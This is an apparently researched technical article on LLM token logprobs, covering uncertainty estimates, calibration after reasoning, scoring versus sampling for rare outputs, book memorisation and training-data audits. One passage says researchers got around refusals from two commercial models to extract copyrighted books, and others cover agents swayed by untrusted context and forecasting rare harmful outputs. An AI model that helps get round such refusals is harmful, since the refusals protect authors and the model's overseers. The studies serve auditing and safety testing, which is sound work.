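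*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.999 between top-20 entropy and exact entropy, so the top 20 tokens are enough to rank positions by uncertainty. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a constant error. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) found that using only the top 10 tokens shifted a related measure of certainty by a constant but barely changed the entropy. A top-20 list is therefore usually good enough for comparing positions, but a claim about the exact entropy of open-ended text should include the two bounds.

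### When the displayed numbers differ from those used in the draw

The logprobs that vLLM returns by default leave out the effects of temperature, repetition penalties, bans on particular words, and top_k and top_p limits.

OpenAI's chat reference explains how its settings affect the draw, but not whether the returned logprobs reflect them. In *Is there a way to receive the top_p probabilities?*, a user published a response showing that the logprobs don't reflect top_p. The user asked GPT-4o mini for the first line of a haiku about a kitten, with top_p at 0.5, and the response still listed 20 candidates for the first token. "Soft" and "Wh" were listed at 41% each. Together they exceeded the 50% limit, so only those two could be drawn. Each therefore had a 50% chance, while "Tiny" had no chance despite being listed at 9%.

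Callers can also add a bias to the logit of a chosen token. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user reported that since 3 March 2024 OpenAI's token bias had affected sampling but not the returned logprobs. In the soup example, adding 3 to the logit of "gone" would raise its chance of being sampled from 3% to 40%, but if the report is right, a display would still show 3%.

A required format has a similar effect. When a caller specifies a grammar or a data structure, the server can block every token that would break it. If only "ready" and "gone" were allowed after "The soup is", the server would choose "ready" 73% of the time, but the token's logprob from before the restriction would still correspond to 8.7%.

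The evidence is weaker for special tokens, such as those that end a message or start a function call (a request to use a tool). A user in *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens* claims that OpenAI removes these tokens from the list and rescales the rest. If so, and a function call had a hidden probability of 30%, a word displayed at 70% would have had a true probability of 49%. A post in *Logit_bias not working as expected* makes the same claim about function calls and adds that the returned values never included temperature. Neither thread contains data on the hidden tokens. OpenAI's sample lists an end marker as the alternative to "How", which conflicts with the claim about end markers, but the claim about function calls remains untested.

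Another user, in *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses*, accuses OpenAI of tampering because the logprobs within a list differ by multiples of 0.125 and the probabilities in some lists add up to more than 100%. Low-precision arithmetic would also produce such steps. The excess over 100% is tiny. In one list, the top token's probability rounds to 100% and the next token's is about one in 14 billion. The steps limit precision, since a difference of 0.125 changes the ratio between two probabilities by 13%. *Playing with Temperature and Top-p in Open AI's API* reports that the numbers vary noticeably between calls and recommends averaging several.

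### The distribution and the computation behind it

A display of token probabilities shows the network's output at each step, and different computations can produce the same output. A model that had learned the height of Mount Bartle Frere in training and one that copied it from a document in the prompt could both give "611" a probability of 99.3%. Some descriptions of these displays therefore go further than the data. Columbia University describes TokenProbe as showing "how language models think in real-time", *LLM-FACETS* suggests that auditors can use its colours to see when a model is "guessing", and OpenAI's recipe refers to alternatives "the model considered".

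The network scores every token in the vocabulary, including those that would make no sense, so a token's place on the list doesn't mean that the model weighed it as a possible answer. Each score depends on a set of numbers stored for that token, and two tokens with very similar numbers get similar logits whatever the context. *Correlation and Navigation in the Vocabulary Key Representation Space of Language Models* (Peng, An and Shang, 2025) investigated whether this similarity creates spurious correlations in the distribution. A token could rank high partly because its stored numbers resemble those of the top token. A researcher needs the model's weights and activations to investigate how it arrived at a distribution, and an API that returns logprobs doesn't provide them.

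## Uncertainty estimates from token probabilities

Token probabilities show how likely the model was to write each token, but users usually want to know whether the answer is right. Researchers have found several ways to estimate this, and they work fairly well for short answers and classification. Methods that rely on the answer's own logprobs work much less well when the model has reasoned at length before answering.

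### Four meanings of "confidence"

If a model is said to be 90% confident in its answer to "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", the 90% can refer to the probability of one token in the answer, of the answer's whole wording, of its meaning however it is worded, or of its being correct.

| Reply | Probability of the first token | Probability of the rest | Probability of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Eliot | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
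| It was George Eliot | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Mary Ann Evans | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| It was Jane Austen | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, so the first three replies give the same answer. No first token has a probability above 0.40, and no single wording has one above 0.36. But the probabilities of the three wordings add up to 0.92, which is the probability that the model gives this answer.

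Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to produce an answer, not how likely that answer is to be correct. A model could give a probability of 0.92 to a wrong answer if its training text often repeated the same mistake. An answer's probability matches its chance of being correct only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 92% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.92 are right. Checking calibration therefore requires many answers.

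The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, so a perfect score is zero.

Many uses only require a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. Assigning 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one would raise its AUROC to 1 but make its calibration poor.

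### Four estimators and the access they need

| Estimate | What the caller does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average logprob | Averages the logprobs of the answer's tokens | Logprobs of the drawn tokens, one call |
| Yes/no self-evaluation | Asks the model whether the answer is true and reads the probability of "yes" | A top-k list, one extra call |
| Semantic entropy | Samples several answers and groups them by meaning | Text only (logprobs optional), several calls |
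| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a percentage | Text only, often in the same call |

**Average logprob.** The total logprob of a reply falls with every added token, so researchers often divide it by the number of tokens. If each word is one token, "George Eliot" has a total of −1.02 and an average of −0.51. "It was George Eliot" has a lower total, −1.14, but a higher average, −0.28, because "was" and "Eliot" are certain given the words before them. As probabilities, the averages are 0.60 and 0.75, although the answer is the same. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this by using the lowest token probability in the answer, on the grounds that one wrong digit makes a number wrong.

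*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) introduced yes/no self-evaluation. The caller samples an answer, asks the model in a new prompt whether that answer is true, and reads the probability of "True" at the next position. Later versions use "yes" and "no" and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of both. If "yes" has probability 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, the score is 0.75.

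Asking a model whether its own answer is true or false turns an answer with many possible wordings into a choice between two tokens. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They did not expect good calibration without the options, because wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability. Self-evaluation was harder than multiple choice because the models tended to rate their own answers as plausible. Results improved when a model was shown several of its other sampled answers before evaluating one.

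**Semantic entropy.** Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with wording directly. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question (they used ten).
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model decides this.
3. Add up the probabilities of the wordings in each group and calculate the entropy over the groups.

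If P(c) is the total probability of the wordings in group c, the formula is

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

In the *Middlemarch* example, the groups are Eliot, with probability 0.92, and Austen, with probability 0.08. The semantic entropy is 0.92 × 0.083 + 0.08 × 2.526, or 0.28 nats. The entropy over the four wordings is 1.28 nats, so 1 nat of that is uncertainty about how to phrase the answer.

A caller without logprobs can use the share of samples in each group instead. If nine of ten samples name Eliot, the estimate is 0.33 nats. This version is coarser, since there is a 43% chance that all ten samples would name Eliot and give an estimate of zero. Farquhar and colleagues still found that it performed about as well as the version with logprobs, and they used it for GPT-4, which did not return logprobs at the time.

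Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for self-evaluation. The models, which included Llama 2, are now several generations old. The grouping step can also separate answers that mean the same thing. In one case it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", which resulted in uncertainty about a date the model had right. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, semantic entropy is zero.

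A caller can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works through any text interface. These numbers tend to bunch together. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to label the sentiment of sentences and state its confidence. It used only eight different values on the whole dataset, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. With so few values, there may be no cut-off that sets aside the least certain tenth of the answers.

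### Short answers and classification

Logprobs are best suited to estimating uncertainty when the answer is a single label. The label has one wording, so the probability of its token is close to the model's probability for the answer, and the API returns it without an extra call. In an example from Together AI, a small model sorts emails into four categories. The probability of its chosen label is about 0.99 for a clear case and often between 0.5 and 0.7 for ambiguous emails. The program can send any email with a probability below 0.85 to a larger model.

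The cut-off has to be set separately for each model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, combined six confidence signals into one score. When the score was fitted on Google's Gemma 3 family and applied to the Olmo 3 family, its calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 when it was fitted on Olmo 3 itself.

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared the main methods on four classification datasets. The table gives averages for Qwen3-32B, with cost relative to asking for the label alone.

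| Method | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label token | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0× |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7× |
| Stated confidence, weighted by logprobs | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7× |
| Two guesses, each with a stated confidence | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3× |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0× |
| Average stated confidence over four samples | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8× |

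Stated confidence beat the label's probability, the cheapest signal, on both measures. A third measure was the average accuracy of the remaining answers as a caller rejects more and more of the least certain ones. On this measure, the label's probability scored 0.723 and stated confidence scored 0.713, partly because stated confidence values are bunched together and leave few thresholds for rejecting answers.

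The weighted version combines the two. Suppose the model writes "95", with probabilities of 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 8 as the first digit, and 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0 as the second. The expected value is 87 for the tens plus 4 for the units, or 91%. On the sentiment dataset, this increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630. To reach 98% accuracy there, a caller had to reject 39.7% of the answers when using plain stated confidence and 28.1% when using the weighted version. The method works with an ordinary logprob interface because a top-20 list has room for all ten digits.

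Repeated sampling did worst, but four samples allow only a few levels of agreement. For a one-token label, sampling also roughly estimates a probability that the logprob gives exactly.

The wording problem returns when answers are a few words long. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open-weight models on four question sets. They kept each answer fixed and measured the average probability of its tokens after different prompts. The AUROC was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a confidence. The models' stated confidence scored 0.702, so it looked better than token probability measured after the bare question but worse than token probability measured after the original prompt.

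Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess, probably because it removes competing full-sentence replies. A caller who reads the logprobs returned with an answer gets the more favourable measurement automatically, because those logprobs already reflect the prompt that produced the answer. But the same change made the scores overconfident. After the original prompt, the average token probability was above the model's accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and question set, so these numbers are more useful for ranking answers than as literal probabilities.

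### When the judge is almost always certain

Developers also use the probability of "yes" to decide which answers a person should review. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested this practice with three open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model solved problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition mathematics), then judged its own solutions.

The researchers had the full distribution, so they could test the effect of using only a commercial API's top-20 list. This changed the AUROC by less than 0.0001, because "yes" and "no" were almost always among the top tokens. But between 68% and 96% of the scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. The last two columns of the table show what happens if a person reviews the 5% of answers with the lowest scores.

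| Model and problems | Scores within 0.02 of 0 or 1 | AUROC, verdict only | AUROC, probability of "yes" | Share of errors found | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, GSM8K | 96% | 0.703 | 0.848 | 26% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 96% | 0.582 | 0.873 | 31% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 75% | 0.545 | 0.697 | 12% | 28% |
| Gemma 3, MATH | 95% | 0.602 | 0.822 | 20% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, MATH | 89% | 0.614 | 0.848 | 16% | 19% |
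| Llama 3.1, MATH | 68% | 0.522 | 0.696 | 8% | 10% |

Scores this close to 0 or 1 are saturated, but they can still rank answers. Suppose "no" has a logprob of −7 after one answer and −9 after another. "Yes" then has a probability of about 99.91% after the first and 99.99% after the second. Both round to 100%, but the unrounded scores still rank the second answer higher. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, small differences like these, which rounding would erase, account for much of the rise in AUROC from 0.582 to 0.873.

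The ranking fails when a model gives "yes" as high a probability for a wrong solution as for a right one. A longer list of tokens can't fix that, since the added tokens would have almost no probability. Llama 3.1 had the least saturated scores and the lowest AUROC, so saturation can't be the main cause of poor ranking here.

Gemma 3 made 80 errors in 1,319 answers on GSM8K. Reviewing the 66 answers with the lowest scores would catch 21 of those errors. A classifier trained on the model's activations caught 39 with the same amount of review, but this method requires access to the weights and thousands of labelled answers. The lowest share of errors caught, 8% for Llama 3.1 on MATH, is close to the maximum of 10%, because half of the model's answers were wrong and only 5% were reviewed.

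### What post-training and reasoning do to the signal

Training a base model to predict text rewards it for matching how often each continuation occurs. Developers then post-train it to produce answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. This shifts probability towards a few favoured answers, whether or not they are correct as often as their probabilities imply.

Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences looked miscalibrated, but that adjusting the temperature corrected most of this on several tests. At a temperature of 2, a yes/no split of 99% to 1% becomes 91% to 9%. A caller with logprobs can apply this adjustment afterwards, using labelled answers to choose the temperature. For yes/no questions, it improves calibration but doesn't change how answers rank by confidence. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes another remedy, BaseCal, which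 requires access to both the base model and the post-trained model because it uses signals from the first to calibrate the second.

Long reasoning is harder to correct for, because once the model has settled on an answer, the tokens that repeat it have probabilities close to 1. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured this in models that take images and text, comparing a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that answers directly with one trained to reason first. Their main score measures how well an uncertainty estimate ranks answers for rejection, where 0 is a random order and 1 is a perfect one.

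On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images, reasoning raised accuracy from 64% to 80%, but the score for the answer's probability fell from 0.43 to 0.01, which is almost random. The reasoning and direct versions also differ in training, but prompting the direct version to reason step by step still cut its score to 0.22. The drop was smaller on MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level exam questions, where the reasoning version scored 0.36 and the direct version 0.45.

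Welch and colleagues then tested the cause. They took 3,900 answers to general-knowledge questions about images, all of which had already appeared in the reasoning before the final answer. They masked every mention in the reasoning and recalculated the probability of the same final answer. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for answers without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. So most of the drop in the score came from the answer already being in the text. On MathVista, masking random tokens also made the ranking much worse, so the result there is harder to interpret.

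Althoubi found a similar pattern in text-only models, using Qwen3 with reasoning on and off so that the model's parameters stayed the same. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the answer's logprob had a weight of +0.129 in the combined six-signal score with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. A more probable answer therefore counted as a sign of error once the model had reasoned. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the weight was negative in both cases. These weights also depend on the other five signals, so they are weaker evidence than a test of the logprob alone.

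*How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) also found that reasoning concentrates the distribution, but that correct answers still had lower entropy than incorrect ones. Its tests used questions with a fixed set of options, such as yes or no.

When the final answer has a probability near 1, uncertainty earlier in the text may be more useful. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that entropy was higher in the parts of the reasoning where errors began and stayed higher in the faulty steps that followed. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) describes a "commitment point", after which the model has settled on a line of reasoning and further uncertainty does little to predict the result.

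Someone who runs an open-weight model can read the logprobs at those earlier points, but callers of the closed reasoning models can't. On OpenAI models that appear to return logprobs with reasoning off, a caller could ask the model to show its working in the visible answer and read the logprobs there. Even then, the logprobs would not reveal some errors. In *Beyond the Fork*, a student's blog post, Cui (2025) looked for tokens where a small model was nearly certain but a stronger model had a very different distribution, and found that they were more common in solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

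### What still works after reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, agreement among sampled answers often remains a more reliable measure of uncertainty than logprobs, because the model reasons afresh for each sample. In the MathVista comparison by Welch and colleagues, the score for agreement among ten samples rose from 0.35 without reasoning to 0.77 with it. But on a test of recognising pet breeds, where reasoning did not improve accuracy, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.22.

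Comparing the final answers of sampled solutions can give a better uncertainty estimate than comparing their full texts. In *Entropy-Tree*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 worked solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B. On 500 mathematics problems, the entropy of the final answers had an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.736 for self-evaluation. Semantic entropy, which compares the full texts, had only 0.558, probably because two long solutions rarely imply each other even when they reach the same number. On difficult science questions, final-answer entropy no longer did better than self-evaluation (0.621 versus 0.638).

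Agreement between samples can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time, and reasoning makes repeated errors more common. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched, and the rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the smaller Qwen3 model, it rose from 38% to 51% on the same set of 500 mathematics problems. He also cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for errors that appeared in every sample.

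Althoubi tried weighting each sampled answer's vote by its logprob or by other confidence signals, in 280 combinations of method, model and dataset. None gave a statistically significant improvement over counting the votes equally.

Response length predicted correctness well on the mathematics problems, where shorter responses were more likely to be right. The AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.93 for the eight models Althoubi tested. On multiple-choice questions, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. Anthropic and OpenAI report how many tokens a response used, so callers can try using length on models that return no logprobs, but Althoubi tested only open-weight models.

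Users can also ask any model to state its confidence, but reasoning tends to inflate it. According to *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), reasoning models often stated a confidence above 85% when they were wrong, and more reasoning made them more overconfident. Asking the models to examine their own reasoning before giving a number improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worse.

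## The probability of an answer: scoring a text and repeated sampling

Uncertainty estimates start from an answer the model has given, but auditors often want to know how probable another answer was. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant for a refund, and it replies "We can offer store credit". The logprobs returned with that reply show how probable it was, but the shop's owner may care more about the probability of "You will receive a full refund".

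Logprobs on generated tokens give only a partial answer. If the top-k list for the first position gives "You" a probability of 2%, the refund sentence has a probability of at most 2%, because each further token can only lower it. The owner needs scoring access to get the actual figure, or else has to estimate it by sending the same request many times and counting how often the sentence appears.

### Scoring a fixed text

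To score a text, the software places it after the prompt and runs the network over the whole sequence once. The logprob of the text is the sum of its tokens' logprobs. Scoring involves no random draw, so it has no sampling error, and a probability of one in a trillion takes no longer to compute than one of 50%.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses scoring to test whether AI agents rely on information they should ignore. In a typical case, a user asks an agent to email a contract to Alice, and the context also contains a note naming someone else. The researchers scored a fixed target, such as "recipient = alice@company.com", with and without a competing statement. The score is the sum of the target tokens' log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)).

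Across 450 tasks, a competing statement labelled as trusted lowered the target's score by 2.08 on average, and one labelled as untrusted still lowered it by 1.10. For a one-token target, a drop of 1.10 would reduce a 99% probability to 97%, which a test of the agent's actions would rarely detect. Switching the label changed the action in only 5.4% of these cases.

Liao and colleagues did this with open-weight models. They had to ask GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options instead, which separated high scores from low ones only for GPT-4o mini.

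### How many samples a rare behaviour takes

If each reply shows a behaviour with probability p, and the replies are independent, the probability that n replies all lack it is (1 − p)^n. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is therefore absent from 1,000 samples about 90% of the time. To see it at least once with probability q, a caller needs

n ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

samples. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, checked this formula on 250 Wikipedia passages. They scored each passage once, then generated 1,000 continuations with the open-weight model Pythia 6.9B, and the two methods agreed.

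| Probability of the behaviour | Chance that 1,000 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cost of those samples | Samples to measure it within about 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 | $13 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | $132 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | $1,320 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 3 million | $132,000 | 100 million |

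The costs are for requests with 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, including reasoning, at the November 2026 prices of Claude Fable 5.2 ($8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens). At the same input price, scoring one text of that length would cost about one cent if Anthropic offered scoring.

Measuring a probability takes far more samples than detecting it, because a single occurrence gives only a rough idea of the rate. The random error in a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, so 100 occurrences give an estimate within about 20% (two standard errors). *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives similar figures of about 300 samples to detect a probability of 1% and about 100,000 to estimate one of 0.1% reliably.

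If the behaviour never appears in n samples, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is roughly 3/n, which comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. After 1,000 samples without an occurrence, the rate could still be 0.3%, 30 times the example's rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling also can't rank very small probabilities. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that probabilities of 10^−10 and 10^−20 both give a sample average of zero almost every time.

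A single sample at temperature zero can miss an answer that the model often gives under ordinary sampling. Hayes and colleagues describe a passage that Pythia 12B continued correctly with a probability of 16.2% under ordinary sampling, or about once in six tries. At the 37th token of the continuation, the correct token was only the second most probable, so a server that always picks the top token would never produce the passage.

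### A behaviour covers many texts

Scoring a text gives the exact probability of that specific wording. The shop's assistant could promise a refund in thousands of ways, so the probability of one wording is only a lower bound on the probability that it promises a refund.

The probability of one exact wording can be much lower than the total probability of nearly identical wordings. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave Llama 1 13B a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and found that it assigned the book's next 50 tokens a probability of 0.143. Two slightly altered versions had probabilities of 0.148 and 0.067, so the total probability of an exact or near-exact copy was at least 0.358. Scoring every variant is infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10^12 texts differ from a 50-token passage in at most two places.

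Their solution is a search that extends the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of those that end close to the original. The total is still a lower bound, but a better one. In one test, the search gave a total equal to 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples, using about as much computation as 20 samples. The search needs the list of likely next tokens after every partial text, so an interface that only scores finished texts is not enough.

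Repeated sampling counts every sampled wording of the answer that a reader or classifier recognises, including wordings nobody thought to score, but it misses those too rare to appear in the sample.

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, but a score applies only after one particular piece of reasoning. Suppose the assistant concludes in half of its reasoning that the customer should get a refund, and in the other half that the customer should not. It promises a refund half of the time, but the refund sentence might score close to 1 after the first kind of reasoning and close to 0 after the second. Repeated sampling averages over the reasoning automatically. A caller who runs the model can also combine the methods by sampling several pieces of reasoning, scoring the answer after each and averaging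 the scores.

### Memorised books

Research on memorised books shows how much scoring can add. Models sometimes store parts of their training text closely enough to reproduce them, and authors suing AI companies want to know whether this happened to their books.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters. For each passage, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and computed the probability it assigned to the next 50.

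Even with a geometric mean probability of 0.9 per token, a 50-token continuation has a probability of 0.9^50, or 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised at 0.1% or more, which corresponds to a mean of 0.87 per token. Detecting continuations at that threshold by sampling would take about 3,000 tries per passage. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 passages, so the book would require about 81 million tries.

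Most models had memorised little of most books, but there were large exceptions. For Llama 3.1 70B, continuations with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book, but only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, Llama's developer. The model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages across the whole collection the books came from, so an average is a poor guide to how much of a particular author's book a model has memorised.

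To check for false alarms, the researchers also scored books published after the models' training. No continuation in the 2025 novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* reached a probability of 10^−15, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. The 0.1% threshold was a trillion times higher, so it almost certainly missed some memorised text.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied four commercial models without using logits or logprobs. The researchers supplied a short opening from a book, repeatedly asked for more, and compared the output with the original. They had to get around initial refusals from two of the models.

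Without probabilities, Ahmed and colleagues had to rely on the length of the matching text as evidence. They counted only near-exact blocks of at least 100 words, which a model is very unlikely to produce by chance. In single runs on the first *Harry Potter* book, they recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their runs on other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. None of the four models could continue a novel published after their training.

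| Question | Scores from open-weight models (2025) | Text from commercial models (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model memorised this passage? | Yes, if its probability is above the threshold | Yes, if it appears in a long near-exact block |
| How likely is the passage to appear? | Known for each passage, given the text before it | Unknown |
| Which parts of the book are memorised? | Every part is tested | Only parts the run reached |
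| Which model has memorised more? | Comparable, with the same passages and settings | Not comparable, because settings differed |
| What does a failure show? | A low probability after that opening | A refusal, an unsuitable setting or no memorisation |

Failures are hard to interpret without scores, as the GPT-4.1 result shows. The model refused to continue after the first chapter, so the 4.0% mostly reflects where the run stopped. The researchers recovered more text when they started from the openings of other chapters.

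### How sampling can overstate memorisation

Drawing many samples makes rare events visible, including coincidences. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that commercial models further trained on one author's books could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book left out of that further training. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this measurement is invalid. Cooper also co-wrote the two book studies above, which use stricter measures.

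For each excerpt, the disputed method gave the model a detailed summary and generated 100 versions. For a book of 300 excerpts, this produces 30,000 outputs, or about 100 times as much text as the book. A word in the book counted as covered if it was part of a run of five or more words that also appeared in any output. The usual minimum for a match in this research is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

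Arithmetic supports Cooper's objection. If a five-word phrase has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any one output by coincidence, it has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 outputs. The method removed five-word overlaps with the summary, but shorter hints remained. The study also found some matches of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as genuine, so these need separate treatment from the short matches. Without a comparison on books the models had never seen, nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is coincidence.

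*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also found that three models reproduced largely the same parts of each book, and took this as a sign of shared training data. That is plausible for long passages, but all three models would also reproduce predictable phrases without shared training data.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) turn the missing comparison into a formal test. They score the suspected passage and a set of similar passages that the model can't have seen. If m of the N comparison passages score at least as high as the suspected passage, the p-value is (m + 1)/(N + 1). A passage that outscores all 99 comparison passages has a p-value of 0.01, meaning that an otherwise similar passage that was new to the model would do this only once in 100 times.

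Comparing passages from the training data with passages outside it matters most for short texts. OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, exactly reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from that data. It did so about a quarter as often for passages outside the data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was text the model could predict without having trained on it.

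For 50-token continuations from books, the same approach gave thresholds between 10^−27 and 10^−21 for Llama 3.1 70B. Even 10^−27 corresponds to a mean token probability of 0.29, which can be suspiciously high for distinctive prose. Sampling would take about 3 × 10^27 tries to produce such a continuation. Scoring can therefore show that a model has memorised a passage even if no user will ever get the model to produce it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose calling a passage "extractable" only if the model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of requests. This definition distinguishes text that a model has stored from text that it is likely to output.

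### Auditing training data

Training-data audits address the broader question of whether the developer used a particular document at all. The signal is weaker than for near-exact reproduction, because training on a text may raise its probability only slightly.

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, November 2026) sets out a procedure that requires the probability of every token in a submitted text, some documents whose status the auditor already knows, and a separate set of documents that the developer did not use.

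1. Split each document into chunks and score them. One measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negated logprob, which is lower for text the model predicts well. Another averages the logprobs of only the least predictable tokens.
2. Use the documents of known status to learn how to combine these measures into one score per chunk.
3. Combine the chunk scores into a document score that gives extra weight to strong evidence, so that a few telling passages are not lost in a long book.
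4. Compare the document score with those of known unused documents to get a p-value.
5. When testing a whole collection, adjust for the number of tests, so that wrongly accused documents make up no more than a chosen share of the final list on average.

If that share is set at 10%, a list of 50 suspected documents would typically contain at most about five that the developer never used. Niu and colleagues prove that the error limits hold if the unused documents resemble the target documents in everything except their use in training.

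That condition is hard to meet. One of their case studies treats 105 classic books published by 2021 as probably used and 60 books published in 2023 as unused. Classics differ from new books in style and subject, and other writers quote them more often, so a model could score them differently without having trained on the books themselves. An audit of fine-tuning data is easier to control, because the auditor can score each document with the model before and after fine-tuning. Niu and colleagues assume access to both versions of the model.

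An auditor also needs an interface that scores submitted text. OpenAI's chat interface and Anthropic's API did not offer this in November 2026, so the procedure was practical mainly for open-weight models. The auditor may also have to get the documents of known status from the developer whose training data is under investigation.

### Forecasting behaviours that have not yet appeared

A developer may test a model on 1,000 prompts and then release it to users who send millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate how the model will behave at that larger scale. Each prompt has its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, and most of the danger comes from the prompts with the highest probabilities.

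The method measures those probabilities and extrapolates the highest ones to larger sets of prompts. Suppose the highest probability is typically about one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. The logprobs are −13.8 and −9.2, so using ten times as many prompts moved the highest logprob a third of the way to zero. If the pattern continues, the highest logprob will be −6.1 among 10,000 prompts and −4.1 among 100,000. These are probabilities of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60, although no tested prompt exceeded 1 in 10,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest values, with −ln(−ln p) on one axis and the logarithm of the number of prompts on the other.

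Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic and could read logprobs from Claude models, which outside customers can't. They scored fixed pieces of harmful text after 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, which took one pass per prompt. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here, and over all the settings they tried, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

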